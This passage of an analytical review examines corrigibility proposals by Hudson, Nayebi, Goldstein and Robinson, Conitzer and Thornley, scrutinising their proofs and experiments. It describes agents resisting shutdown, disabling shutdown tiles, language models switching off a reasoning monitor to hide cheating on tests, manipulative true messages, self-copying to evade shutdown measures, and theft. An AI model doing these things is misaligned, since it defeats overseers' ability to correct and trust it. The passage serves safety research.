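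Theorem 4.1 shows that the transformed goal passes this test. It passes because the agent receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out. Suppose the critic assigns 10 to delivering a parcel and 3 to rewriting the critic, because rewriting does little for the original goal. Once rewritten, the critic would assign 1,000 to everything. The agent still gets only 3 for choosing the rewrite, because the unaltered critic assesses that choice. Later rewards don't count, so the agent gains nothing from the inflated numbers.

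The theorem also covers agents that learned the wrong goal in training, as long as the wrong goal gives the same rewards as the right one wherever the agent's goal is intact. Like the performance guarantee, it requires that the effects of an action don't depend on the agent's goal. It also assumes that the agent has learned to ignore future rewards. If the agent gave the next step's reward even a tenth of the weight of the current one, the critic's future report of 1,000 would add 100 to the value of rewriting the critic. Hudson thinks it reasonable to regard this short-sightedness as the default in training, and long-term goals as something an agent would have to learn, but doesn't claim to be certain about what happens inside neural networks.

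A companion result supports the emphasis on timing. If the agent has enough actions available, every goal that is safe from tampering in this way must reward the choice of action rather than its consequences.

The theorem doesn't cover self-modification that is useful for the task. Suppose that deleting the code that accepts updates would free memory. The prediction already assumes that the agent refuses updates, so the agent loses nothing by deleting the code, and the extra memory makes deletion slightly better than leaving the code alone. This isn't tampering by Hudson's definition, because the agent benefits from the memory and not from the change of goal. Soares and colleagues found that an indifferent agent would do the same. To prevent the deletion, designers would have to count the altered agent as a successor and include the deletion in A_NRC.

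### Experiments with correct labels and no successors

None of Hudson's three experiments included a forged signal, a mislabelled channel or an action that created another agent, so they tested the incentives but neither detector.

The first used a version of the grid with two shutdown tiles, one designated and one not. Each tile had a 90% chance of shutting the agent down and its own button to disable it. The agent could refuse a signal only from the designated tile, so the simulation always distinguished the two kinds of signal correctly. Hudson wanted agents to disable the undesignated tile and then cross the designated one, accepting shutdown if it came.

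Reaching the target earned a reward of 32, discounted for delay. Hudson compared the transformation with ordinary training, with rewards of 2 or 128 for accepting shutdown, and with agents that had no way to refuse. He trained 64 agents with each method. For the tests that began with both tiles active, the table shows how many agents accepted shutdown from the designated tile and how many disabled it.

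| Training method | Accepted shutdown | Disabled the designated tile |
|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility transformation | 57 of 64 | 2 of 64 |
| Ordinary training | 4 of 64 | 7 of 64 |
| Reward of 2 for shutdown | 4 of 64 | 7 of 64 |
| Reward of 128 for shutdown | 6 of 64 | 7 of 64 |
| No power to refuse | 0 of 64 | 40 of 64 |

With a 90% chance of a signal, 57 is about the most that could be expected. The last row supports Hudson's reason for offering a refusal, since most agents that couldn't refuse took extra steps to avoid being asked. When the designated tile was inactive from the start, all 64 transformed agents reached the target.

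The comparison with large rewards is less informative. The reward for accepting shutdown was four times the reward for reaching the target, yet 48 of those 64 agents refused shutdown. They had evidently not learned to pursue their reward well, so the experiment doesn't show what a better-trained agent would do with the same rewards.

In the second experiment, agents collected fruit and earned a reward of 1 for each piece, ripe or unripe. Picking unripe fruit under supervision had a 90% chance of triggering an update, after which the agent would follow a policy of collecting only ripe fruit. Hudson trained 32 agents by each method and tested each agent in 1,024 random environments at each of three densities of fruit. Transformed agents accepted an update in 95% to 98% of tests and ordinary agents in about 5%. Agents that couldn't refuse updates learned to avoid supervised fruit. Where fruit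 was plentiful, they picked 0.33 supervised pieces on average, compared with 7.82 for ordinary agents, and they picked fewer ripe pieces. A reward of 64 for accepting updates worked nearly as well as the transformation where fruit was plentiful, but acceptance fell to 74% where fruit was scarce.

The third experiment, in the ICML version, used prompts instead of training. Hudson gave three language models 64 coding problems whose tests no honest solution could pass, and told them to cheat. A fourth model monitored their reasoning, and Hudson warned them that their code wouldn't run if this monitor detected an intention to cheat. When the models were told to pass the tests without being caught and given a command that switched the monitor off, they used the command in 73.4% of cases on average. The rate was 100% for GLM-5-Turbo, 87.5% for Kimi-K2.5 and 32.8% for GPT-OSS-120B, which often refused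 to take part.

Under a prompt based on the transformation, the average fell to 1.0%. The models' attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17.3% to 0.1%, though they kept cheating at about the same rate. But the new prompt told them to act as though they would disable the monitor, "without actually disabling the monitor", whereas the earlier prompt told them not to get caught, so the models may have just followed two different instructions. A third prompt that kept the original goal and only forbade disabling the monitor would have helped separate the effect of the transformation from that of the ban. Hudson expects training on transformed rewards to produce more robust behaviour than prompting, but hasn't yet tested this on language models.

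## Nayebi's five-part utility: detectors written as predicates

Hudson leaves honesty and side effects to the agent's original goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, by Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University, builds both into the utility function, along with obedience and protection of the switch. Nayebi first posted the paper in July 2025 and, in a revised workshop version published in February 2026, claims "the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game".

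Nayebi writes the detectors as predicates, such as whether the switch works and whether a message is true. The formulas make clear what the agent has to recognise but not how to recognise it.

### The game and the five utilities

The off-switch game is a standard model of an assistant and a human who can turn it off. In Nayebi's version, neither of them sees the full state of the world. The assistant sends a message and chooses one of three moves. It can disable the switch and act, propose an action and wait for an answer, or turn itself off. If it waits, the human replies ON or OFF, and the action goes ahead only if the reply is ON.

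The assistant maximises a weighted sum of five scores. The weights below are an invented example.

| Utility | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | 1 for waiting, −1 for either other move | 8 |
| Switch access | 0 if the chance that the switch works is unchanged, down to −1 | 5 |
| Truthfulness | 1 if every message is true, −1 if any is false | 4 |
| Low impact | 0 if a set of other measures is unchanged, down to −1 | 3 |
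| Task | Between −B and B | 1 |

Nayebi calls this ordering lexicographic, meaning that a lower utility should matter only if the higher ones are equal. Dictionaries order words the same way, comparing second letters only if the first letters match. A weighted sum can imitate this ordering because the task score has a limit, B.

If B is 1, an assistant that waits scores at least 8 − 4 − 3 − 1 = 0, even if it lies, has the greatest possible impact and fails at its task. An assistant that doesn't wait scores at most −8 + 4 + 1 = −3, which is at least 3 lower. By the same method, among assistants that wait, honest ones score at least 3 more than dishonest ones. Among those that wait and are honest, low-impact ones score at least 1 more than the others.

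In slides for the workshop, Nayebi lists two faults in the finite penalties that Soares and colleagues considered: an unlimited task reward can outweigh the penalties, and an agent can look for loopholes in their definitions. Limiting the task score removes the first fault. Removing the second depends on how accurately the other scores detect lies, damage and impact.

Deference needs little detection because a program can identify it from the name of the move. According to Theorem 1, every optimal assistant waits, preserves the switch, tells the truth, minimizes its impact and otherwise pursues its task. The proof doesn't use the weight on switch access, because it assumes that waiting never disables the switch, and deference already rules out the one move that does. If an assistant could damage the switch while nominally waiting, the designers would need a detector for the damage.

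### Whether the switch still works

That detector is the predicate ButtonFunctional, which returns 1 in a state if waiting and then receiving OFF would lead to a shutdown state.

The July 2025 version counts every state that results from waiting and then hearing OFF as a shutdown state. Read literally, this definition makes ButtonFunctional true everywhere. If someone cuts the wire and the assistant keeps running after the human says OFF, the resulting state still counts as a shutdown state. No action can then change the predicate's value, so the switch-access score is always zero.

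The workshop version corrects this by recording separately whether the assistant is on or off, and counting only states where it is off as shutdown states. If the wire is cut, the assistant stays on and the predicate is 0. But the fault seems to return in the paper's multi-step game, where the switch can't fail because the rules shut the assistant down whenever either player chooses OFF.

The corrected score also penalises repairs. It subtracts any difference between the chance that the switch works after the assistant's move and the chance if the assistant had done nothing. If a switch has a 60% chance of working and the assistant makes it fully reliable, the score is −0.4, the same as for reducing a fully reliable switch to 60%. Nayebi intends the score to preserve access to the switch, not maximise it. This removes any reason for the assistant to accumulate ways of being shut down, but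 it also discourages the repairs that Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible agent to make.

The workshop version adds a measure of reachability to the low-impact score, because a working switch is of little use if nobody can reach it. The measure is the highest probability, over everything the environment might do, that the assistant is off within k steps. Nayebi sets k to 1 "for maximum stringency", but this can make the measure less strict. Suppose the operator is three steps from the switch and approves a new door without realising that it will lock her out. Even without the door, she would still be two steps away after one step, so the measure is 0 either way. The next round misses the lockout too, because its comparison starts with the door already in place. With k set to 3, the measure would detect the lockout.

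No value of k would detect an assistant that persuades the operator never to use the switch, because the measure depends on what the operator could do, and persuasion doesn't change that.

### True messages and misleading ones

The second predicate, True, checks whether the assistant's messages are true. Each message belongs to a formal language and has a truth set, which contains every combination of world state and assistant observation that makes the message true. The predicate returns 1 if the actual combination is in the set. Its value therefore depends on the actual state of the world, which the assistant can't fully see.

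This is a problem for the proof. Suppose the assistant is 95% sure that a valve is closed, and the human will approve its plan only if told without qualification that it is closed. The task score is 1 if the plan goes ahead with the valve closed, −1 if it goes ahead with the valve open, and 0 if the human refuses. With the weights above, saying "the valve is closed" earns an expected 4 × 0.9 from truthfulness and 0.9 from the task, for a total of 4.5. Silence earns 4, so the assistant makes the statement, even though it has a 5% chance of being false.

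Under Theorem 1, an optimal assistant sends only true messages. Nayebi proves this by replacing each false message with a true one or with silence and showing that the total utility rises. But the assistant chooses its message from its observation alone, and in the valve example the observation doesn't reveal which case it is in. The theorem appears to hold only if the assistant's observations determine whether each message it might send is true. The false statement about the valve is an honest mistake, but it shows that the proof assumes the assistant can detect falsehoods better than it actually can.

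True messages can also mislead. In the last step of the proof, the assistant has several true, low-impact messages available and sends the one with the highest expected task score, given how the human is likely to respond. If a new pump delivers 20% more water but corrodes the pipes, and the task score counts only water, the assistant will report the extra water and omit the corrosion, and the human will approve the pump. Selecting true messages this way is manipulation, but True returns 1 for each of them.

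Nayebi acknowledges that a true message can omit crucial information, and relies on the low-impact score to block statements that mislead people into irreversible outcomes. This score adapts attainable utility preservation, a method that Alex Turner and two colleagues proposed. Designers choose a list of measures, such as whether the power supply is intact, and the score averages how much each one changes compared with the assistant doing nothing. If corrosion affects a measure on the list and the assistant predicts it, the pump lowers the score, but otherwise the omission carries no penalty.

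Adding measures to the list catches more cases but makes each measure count for less. With ten measures, completely changing one lowers the average by only 0.1. The low-impact weight would then have to be more than 20 times the task weight, compared with three times in the example. The workshop version suggests two remedies for very small impacts. Rounding every impact up to a minimum size would cause more false alarms, because trivial effects would be treated as serious. Ignoring impacts below a threshold would cause more misses.

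A strict score can also give the assistant a reason to get itself shut down, which requirement 3 forbids. If carrying out the task unavoidably changes one of the measures and being refused changes none, the assistant does better by choosing a true message that makes the human say OFF. The proof avoids this by assuming that the assistant can always find a message with no impact.

### Successors that inherit the utilities

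In the multi-step game, the assistant can use an action called spawn to create a sub-agent from code, weights or a prompt. Nayebi's definition of corrigibility requires every sub-agent to be corrigible in all future rounds. Theorem 3 meets this requirement by defining spawn so that sub-agents inherit the five utilities verbatim.

Hudson lists the actions that create disobedient successors, while Nayebi assumes that the one action for creating successors, "spawn", always creates obedient ones. Neither covers an assistant that creates a successor through an ordinary action. Nayebi's examples of ordinary actions include "write", and an assistant that can write a program to disk may not need "spawn" if another process will run the program. Somebody would have to recognise that writing the file created a sub-agent.

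Verbatim copying also preserves faults. If the learned version of True misses a certain kind of lie, every descendant misses it too.

The workshop version adds a predicate for self-modification, which returns 1 if the assistant's utilities and weights are unchanged. It is one of the measures in the low-impact score, so the assistant also scores lower if it gets a human to make the change. The predicate may still not detect some tampering. The first version suggests scoring truthfulness by comparing messages with retrieved documents, and an assistant that edited those documents would change what counted as true without altering its utilities or weights.

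### Worst-case error and average error

Theorem 2 allows for mistakes in the utilities, which designers would probably have to learn from data. It covers a single round and uses two kinds of error. Model error is the largest difference between the learned and true total utility over all possible histories of the round. Control error is how far the expected true utility of the assistant's policy falls below the best possible.

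The three margins from the earlier example reappear here:

- Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅ = 16 − 8 − 3 − 2 = 3
- Δ₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅ = 8 − 3 − 2 = 3
- Δ₃ = −c_min α₄ − 2Bα₅ = 3 − 2 = 1

The αs are the five weights in order. The number c_min is the low-impact score for the smallest impact that counts, which is −1 in this example because the score is all or nothing. A failure means that the assistant doesn't wait, says something false or has an impact. According to the theorem,

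P(failure) ≤ (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (control error + 4 × model error).

The first bracket is 1/3 + 1/3 + 1 = 5/3. If both errors are 0.01, the second bracket is 0.05, and the chance of failure is at most about 8%.

Suppose the learned utility is perfect except that it scores one lie as true, giving that history a truthfulness score of 1 instead of −1. With a weight of 4, the model error is 8, and the bound becomes at least 5/3 × 32, or about 53. A bound on a probability is uninformative once it reaches 1, which happens here at a model error of 0.15. That corresponds to an error of less than 0.04 in the truthfulness score of a single history.

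Raising the weight on truthfulness doesn't help. One missed lie causes a model error of 2α₃, which the theorem multiplies by 4 and divides by Δ₂. Because Δ₂ is always less than 2α₃, the result is more than 4 for any choice of weights.

The abstract describes the guarantee differently, as holding when each utility "is *learned* to mean-squared error ε". Mean-squared error is an average. If the learned truthfulness score is wrong about one history in a million equally likely ones, its mean-squared error is 4 divided by a million, or 0.000004, but the theorem's model error is still 8. To guarantee a model error of 0.01 from the average alone, engineers would need a mean-squared error in the total utility of at most 0.0000000001 across the same million histories, and would have to know that these included every possible history.

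The definition of control error has a similar problem. It uses the true utility, which the designers don't have, so they can't measure it. Under this definition, an assistant that often exploits a missed lie has a large control error, and a small control error is enough to prove that failures are rare, without the model error term. The designers could instead measure how well the assistant does on the learned utility, but they would then need the worst-case model error to draw any conclusion about the true utility.

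### From one round to many

Theorem 3 extends the bound to many rounds, with a discount factor γ that sets how much the next round counts compared with the current one. Each margin must exceed 2B_max γ/(1 − γ), where B_max = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅ bounds the absolute value of a round's total score. This stops later rewards from outweighing a violation now.

In the example, B_max is 21 and the smallest margin is 1, so γ must be below 1/43, which means the assistant must value the next round at less than 2.4% of the current one. Whatever the weights, the condition fails for any γ of 1/9 or more, because the smallest margin is less than α₄ while the first four weights together exceed 4α₄. Nayebi nevertheless claims in the proof that better weights can raise the limit on γ to 1/3 when c_min is −1, and relies on capping rewards beyond that.

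Errors also count for more in later rounds. With γ at 0.02 and both errors at 0.01, the example gives a failure bound of about 40% for the first round, and adding a second round multiplies that bound by 51. If both errors are zero, the bound is zero for any number of rounds, so the theorem is more useful for describing perfect detectors than for determining how much error is tolerable in imperfect ones.

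Corrigibility doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. Nayebi gives the example of a human who approves every proposal. If acting is worth −2 to her and shutting down is worth −1, a fully corrigible assistant waits for her approval, tells the truth and then acts, which leaves her with −2. To prove that the human benefits, Nayebi therefore assumes that she is vigilant in Carey and Everitt's sense. In the multi-step version, the permitted error is proportional to g − B, where g is the lowest expected task score in any round without a failure. Since g can't exceed B, the printed condition never allows an error above zero.

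### Verifying an agent that somebody has modified

Inheritance offers no protection if an attacker overwrites the utilities. A verifier would then have to examine the altered agent and decide whether it will ever violate corrigibility. Nayebi proves that no program can do this correctly for every agent and environment.

The proof uses the halting problem. Alan Turing showed that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. For any program P, one can build an agent that does nothing but run P, then takes one catastrophic action if P stops. This agent is dangerous exactly when P stops, so a perfect verifier would solve the halting problem and therefore cannot exist.

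A corollary extends the result to proposed methods for supervising capable AI systems, such as debates between them. None of these methods can certify every agent as safe for an unlimited time.

The theorem is about verifiers that must always answer, must always be right and must handle any agent. If any of these conditions is dropped, some verification may still be possible. A verifier could be limited to agents with a restricted design, such as those that can only choose from a small set of harmless actions. It could also reject every agent it can't prove safe, which would produce false alarms but no misses. An operator who controls which successors the agent may create only needs to find one acceptable design, not judge every conceivable program.

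Nayebi lists three ways forward: restricted designs, statistical guarantees, and layers of incentives, detection and response. In the first version, Nayebi considers it unlikely that people would restrict the class of agents. In the later slides, Nayebi describes specifying the five utilities as one such restriction, though it doesn't help if an attacker has replaced the agent's utilities.

### Auditing a fixed number of steps

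Limiting the number of steps makes verification easier. The verifier in Proposition 5 simulates the agent for a chosen number of steps, H, and checks for corrigibility violations. It repeats this many times, adds noise to the results to protect private data, and averages them. If the average violation rate is below one quarter, it declares the agent safe. The running time grows manageably with the size of the agent and its environment.

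The paper defines a safe agent as one with zero probability of a violation within H steps, but the test doesn't establish this. An agent that misbehaved in 10% of simulations would average about 0.1, well below the threshold, and would almost always pass. Lowering the threshold would help, but no finite number of random runs can rule out a rare violation. Without the noise, 3,000 clean runs would give 95% confidence that the rate was below about one in 1,000. An agent that runs a million times could still fail hundreds of times at that rate.

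The verifier also needs an executable description of the agent and its environment. If the real environment differs from the simulated one, the result may not carry over. An agent that waits until step H + 1 to misbehave will also pass. Nayebi compares suitable horizons to current safety tests of thousands of tokens (the pieces of text that language models process) and recommends repeated audits. Repeated audits help with a delayed violation only if one catches it before it causes irreversible harm.

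Finally, the verifier needs a detector for violations. A simulator has an advantage here because it has access to the full state of the world it has created and can check a formal message against that state. But it can't fully check the definition's requirement that corrigible sub-agents stay corrigible in all future rounds, because a simulation of H steps leaves out most of those rounds.

### What remains for machine learning

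The first version presents the remaining work as an ordinary machine-learning task. Nayebi argues that once designers have reliable signals for the five utilities, the proofs ensure corrigibility. The risk of reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing what the score was meant to measure, then depends on how well people evaluate the signals.

Nayebi suggests ways to obtain each signal from current language models. Deference could use the probability a model assigns to a stop token. Switch access could use estimates of the agent's causal influence on the switch. Truthfulness could use factual checks such as TruthfulQA, a set of questions on which people often hold false beliefs. Low impact could use distances between a model's internal states, and the task score could come from ordinary training on human feedback.

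The workshop version drops the claim about an ordinary machine-learning task and says the results "do not constitute a turn-key solution for current LLMs".

Machine learning researchers usually measure a model's errors on examples that the model didn't choose. Here, the assistant chooses its own messages to maximise the learned utility. Suppose honest messages lead to a task score of 0, and the one lie in a million that the truthfulness score misses leads to a task score of 1. That lie gets the same truthfulness score as an honest message and a higher task score, so an assistant that finds it tells it every time. As with the penalties in the 2015 model, a low average error doesn't protect against an agent that searches for the errors.

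More data would help if it included the messages the assistant is likely to find. Nayebi recommends continual red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for failures, and this suits the problem better than a larger random sample. But the testers would have to find each exploitable lie before the assistant did, and recognise it as a lie. In the slides, Nayebi also summarises a companion paper as showing that reward hacking is inevitable for agents with limited computing power in large state spaces, and recommends concentrating on the parts that matter most for safety.

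Separating the five utilities limits some of the damage. Designers can test each one separately, and a fault in the truthfulness score doesn't give the assistant a reason to act without approval. The human can still say OFF after the score misses a lie, if something other than the assistant gives her a reason to.

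## Proposals meant to need no manipulation detector

Nayebi's truthfulness score has to detect lies because the assistant can gain by telling them. Two other families of proposals try to remove the incentive to manipulate people, so that nobody has to detect manipulation. One gives the agent the goal of shutting down, and the other trains it to have no preference about when it shuts down. Both still need a detector of some kind, though not always one for manipulation.

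### An agent that wants to shut down

Jarryd Martin and colleagues described a shutdown-seeking agent in 2016. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) explains that the agent's reward is negative everywhere except in a "death" state, which has zero reward and which the agent can't leave. The agent heads for that state as soon as it can, so it is fairly safe but not very useful.

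Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, try to make a shutdown-seeking agent useful by putting obstacles between it and its off-switch. If the designers fear that the agent will learn to hack, they can lock the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic code and offer to open the safe once the agent has done enough work. As long as the agent can't crack the code, its best way to reach the button is to do the work. If it learns to crack codes, it opens the safe and shuts itself down. Designers who worry about internet access could put the shutdown procedure on a website, and those who worry about disobedience could order the agent not to shut down, so that it could shut down only by learning to disobey.

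Goldstein and Robinson call this a tripwire. An agent that wants to keep running has a reason to hide a new ability from its operators, but a shutdown-seeking agent has a reason to use it on the safe immediately. The shutdown-seeking agent also looks for false alarms rather than misses, because a miss leaves it running. If the code is badly chosen, for example, the agent can guess it without any skill at hacking. The agent is then shut down, and the operators lose some work.

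The goal of shutting down also gives the agent less reason to keep checking that it has succeeded. An agent whose goal is to make a thousand paperclips can never be quite certain that it has made them, so it may go on counting and producing more until it competes with people for resources. An agent that has shut down can't do this, although it might take precautions beforehand.

### What the tripwire has to detect

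*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, by Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University, develops the idea with two sandboxes (restricted computing environments), one inside the other. The shutdown button is outside the inner sandbox but inside the outer one. The designers make the outer sandbox as strong as they can and the inner one deliberately weak, so that an agent with any worrying ability can quickly get out of the inner one and reach the button. If the agent can't reach the button, it pursues a secondary goal, such as being helpful.

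One way out of the inner sandbox is a public website that shuts the agent down when anyone visits it on the agent's behalf. An agent that gains free access to the web, directly or through a person, can then shut itself down immediately. For manipulation, Conitzer suggests letting the agent open the inner sandbox by solving puzzles about what other people think and want. The puzzles must be easier than manipulating the agent's actual users. If the agent can manipulate people but can't get out, the designers have made the inner sandbox too strong.

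The inner sandbox is therefore a detector for dangerous abilities, not for acts of tampering. Conitzer sketches a proof that people using it would never create a dangerous AI, and lists what the proof assumes:

- For every dangerous combination of abilities, some combination that is lower in every respect is already enough to leave the inner sandbox.
- People test an AI between those two levels before they build a dangerous one.
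- That AI leaves at once and presses the button.
- People then stop building stronger AIs.

The first assumption requires the designers to anticipate every dangerous ability. Suppose they let an AI reach the button by hacking or persuasion, and it becomes dangerously good at financial fraud while remaining poor at both. It would set off the tripwire if it could, but it can't reach the button, so it pursues its secondary goal instead.

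The second assumption fails if abilities grow in large jumps. An AI that jumps past the test level might still switch itself off, but people would already have built a dangerous AI. The last assumption is about those people, who may be tempted after each shutdown to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again, until the AI that gets out is one they can't contain.

An untriggered tripwire is also hard to interpret. The AI may lack the dangerous ability, or it may have it but also have a different goal from the one its designers tried to teach it. Goldstein and Robinson accept that their proposal doesn't help with an AI that imitates a safe one until people release it.

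### Threats and other ways to get switched off

In the 2015 model, an agent with too high a shutdown reward gives up task utility to get its button pressed. An agent whose only goal is to be shut down has no task utility to give up, so if it expects its operators to switch it off with 90% probability if it finishes its work and 97% probability if it frightens them, it will frighten them. In an example from Goldstein and Robinson, an AI meant to make cute pictures of animals makes disturbing ones to get people to turn it off.

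Goldstein and Robinson see two possible problems with an AI that manipulates people into shutting it down. The manipulation may harm people, or people may shut the AI down so often that it is useless. They treat both as faults in the environment that the designers built, and argue that because the AI's goal is shutdown, designers can fail safely and try again. The next version of the environment can make misbehaviour less rewarding than work. One method is a slow shutdown, which reduces the AI's computing power until it can do nothing to speed up its full shutdown, but doesn't quite switch it off. An AI that expects a slow shutdown after drawing disturbing pictures may prefer to draw cute ones. Manipulation would be a decisive objection only if nobody could design a suitable environment, and Goldstein and Robinson doubt that there is an easy argument for that.

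If operators reserve the slow shutdown for misbehaviour, they need to detect it. They will notice a disturbing picture but may miss a forged fault report that makes a quick shutdown look responsible. They could avoid this problem by using the slow shutdown for every unplanned stop and the quick one only for finished work, but then they would have to recognise finished work, and the AI would have a reason to fake it.

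The claim that failures are safe also leaves out what the AI does before it stops. An AI might disable a hospital's computers to show its operators how dangerous it is, and switching it off would not restore them. Conitzer's exits deal with this better, because an AI that can frighten its operators should already have found an easier way to stop. But the AI must be able to use the exit before it can frighten people, and Conitzer acknowledges that designers may not get all such judgements right.

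Goldstein and Robinson also suggest using shutdown-seeking AIs only to test a development process, then giving deployed AIs some other goal. Users would no longer face an AI whose goal is to be shut down, but the deployed AI would have no tripwire. Although a shutdown-seeking AI accepts shutdown, it is not fully corrigible, because it may resist a correction that would remove its shutdown goal.

### When copies and helpers keep running

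Designers have to define shutdown before they can make it a goal. Goldstein and Robinson suggest that an AI has shut down when its use of computing power falls below a threshold. This is easy to measure on one machine, but the AI may be running on several. If it copies itself to a rented server and stops the original, the reading on the first machine falls to zero while the copy keeps running.

An exact copy of the AI also wants to shut down, so it is less worrying than a copy with some other goal. The greater difficulty is that the AI's behavior depends on what it regards as itself. In a footnote, Goldstein and Robinson consider an AI that regards splitting into two as a kind of death, so it could reach its goal by splitting and leave both halves running. They also consider an AI that regards itself as identical with all its copies and all similar versions. It might try to destroy the whole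 world to make sure they had all stopped. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* lets designers count only harmless shutdowns as safe. That would rule out destroying the world, but they would then need a test for harm.

Helpers with other goals are another problem. Conitzer warns that an AI might release several powerful AIs before it stops, to make sure it really has stopped. Goldstein and Robinson reply that an AI building a helper has the same difficulty as people building an AI: it can't be sure the helper will learn the right goal. It therefore has a reason to make the helper safe, and giving the helper the goal of shutting down is a general way to do that.

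This is a good answer for a helper that works alongside the AI, but a weaker one for a helper that starts work when the AI stops. If the AI wants to stay off permanently, it may want a guard to prevent people from restarting it, and a guard that switched itself off would be no use. A faulty guard could do great harm to everyone else while still keeping the AI off. An AI that wants only a temporary shutdown also has a reason to leave defences behind, because people might permanently disable it while it is off, as Goldstein and Robinson mention.

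Shutdown-seeking therefore mostly replaces one detection problem with others. The designers no longer need to recognise an attempt to avoid shutdown, but they need to test whether the AI has dangerous abilities, whether its work is finished, and whether it and its helpers have all stopped. The ability tests improve on a manipulation detector because the agent tries to trigger them, but it has no such reason to cooperate with the other two tests.

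### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes an agent that neither wants to shut down nor wants to keep running. A trajectory is the course of events up to the agent's shutdown, and its length is the number of time steps before then. POST stands for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories. An agent satisfies it if two things are true:

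1. The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
2. The agent has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

A paperclip-making agent of this kind prefers making two paperclips in one step to making one in one step. But it has no preference between making one paperclip in one step and making a hundred in two steps. If repeatedly offered that second choice, it will sometimes choose the one paperclip and sometimes the hundred.

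A POST agent has what Thornley calls a preferential gap between these options, meaning that an extra paperclip on either side doesn't make it prefer that side. If it were indifferent between them, the extra paperclip would decide the choice. The gap is necessary because an agent that was indifferent between one paperclip in one step and a hundred in two steps, and also between two paperclips in one step and a hundred in two steps, would by consistency be indifferent between one paperclip and two. It would then have no reason to do its job well.

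Thornley argues that a competent agent outside the laboratory never chooses between definite lengths of time before shutdown, because every action leaves some probability, however small, of shutdown at each possible time. Its options are therefore lotteries over the same set of lengths, and it can have preferences between these lotteries. This is a reply to the objection that an agent that chooses at random between lengths would probably resist shutdown about half the time.

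Thornley then assumes that an agent with no preference between several outcomes won't give anything up to change their odds. If an ice-cream shop gives away a flavour chosen by spinning a wheel, a customer with no preference between the flavours won't slip the owner a dollar to bias the spin. Similarly, an agent with no preference between lengths won't give anything up to make an early shutdown more or less likely. Thornley calls this property Neutrality.

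Neutrality doesn't settle a choice between an action that is better if shutdown comes early and one that is better if it comes late. For this Thornley derives a stronger property, Neutrality+. Write u_l for the agent's utility function over trajectories of length l, and X_l for the lottery that action X gives if the length turns out to be l. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

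Σ_l u_l(X_l).

The POST agent doesn't multiply each term by the probability of length l given action X, as an ordinary maximiser would, so it can't raise the total by changing these probabilities. The derivation also assumes, among other conditions, that the agent's preferences are transitive. It requires a common scale for the utility functions of different lengths, which designers set by training the agent to be indifferent between chosen pairs of lotteries.

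Neutrality+ resembles causal indifference, which also adds up the cases while ignoring the agent's effect on their probabilities. But Thornley's agent can correctly believe that it is able to delay its shutdown. It has no preference that would lead it to give anything up for the delay.

### Declining to pay for a later shutdown

In Thornley's main example, an agent that cares only about paperclips can allow shutdown or resist it. Resisting uses resources that would have made one paperclip. The Neutrality+ score in the table gives both trajectory lengths equal weight.

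| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips if shutdown comes early | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if shutdown comes late | 3 | 2 |
| Chance that shutdown comes late | 10% | 90% |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Neutrality+ score | 1 + 3 = 4 | 0 + 2 = 2 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown. The POST agent allows it, because resisting would leave the agent with one paperclip fewer whether it runs for the shorter or the longer time. This doesn't require a definition of resistance. The agent has the same reason to avoid disabling the button, bribing the operator and lying to her, if each uses up something it could have used to make paperclips.

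Thornley thinks resistance almost always has such a drawback for the agent. One exception is an agent that builds its factory in the most convenient place, which happens to be on top of the only shutdown button. He calls this accidental and recommends having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by chance. A false report is a similar exception when it saves the agent work, as it did for Hudson's agent.

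Thorstad compares the agent's reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes. On this argument, a person should never pay because he will prefer to have kept his money whether or not he goes to jail. This ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley discusses a similar case and replies that such reasoning fails only for someone who prefers paying and avoiding the bad outcome to not paying and suffering it. A POST agent has no corresponding preference for a later shutdown, so it makes no mistake by its own standards.

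A POST agent's owner may still lose a lot of money. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and it will earn another $100 if it is still running at the next step. The chance of that is 99% if it works honestly and 1% if it steals, so the expected total is $100 for work and $3 for theft. The POST agent steals, because theft brings in $1 more whether or not the agent is still running at the next step.

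Thornley's answer is that people can shut this agent down and retrain it to avoid illegal actions, but they would first have to notice the theft. The design gives the agent less reason to hide bad behaviour, because a neutral agent won't sacrifice anything to conceal a theft if concealment would only delay its shutdown.

### Values that depend on unlikely events

Hudson objects that agents of this kind can be swayed by very unlikely events. For example, suppose an agent can take $1 now or make an investment that pays $3 at the next step if the agent is still running. Under the Neutrality+ formula, taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. This is sensible if it has a 99% chance of still running, as in Thornley's version of the example, but the agent would also invest if the chance were one in a million.

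Thornley's paper replies in part that designers can choose the common scale so that some trajectory lengths count for less than others, which makes the agent behave as if those lengths were less likely. If a dollar in the longer trajectory counted for less than half as much as a dollar in the shorter one, the agent would take the money now. However, the designers fix the scale in training. An agent whose scale suits a 99% chance of the longer trajectory will keep investing on the day its operators plan to replace it, and one whose scale suits imminent shutdown will neglect investments that would have paid off.

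Unlikely events can also give the agent a reason to resist. Thornley considers an agent that would regard surviving an attempt to resist as evidence of its own power. If it resists and survives, it expects to make 10 paperclips. With equal weights, allowing shutdown still scores 4, but resisting scores 10. A feebler attempt raises the chance of a late shutdown only from 10% to 10.01%, but surviving after so little effort would be even stronger evidence of power. The agent expects 11 paperclips if it survives this attempt, so it chooses the feebler one.

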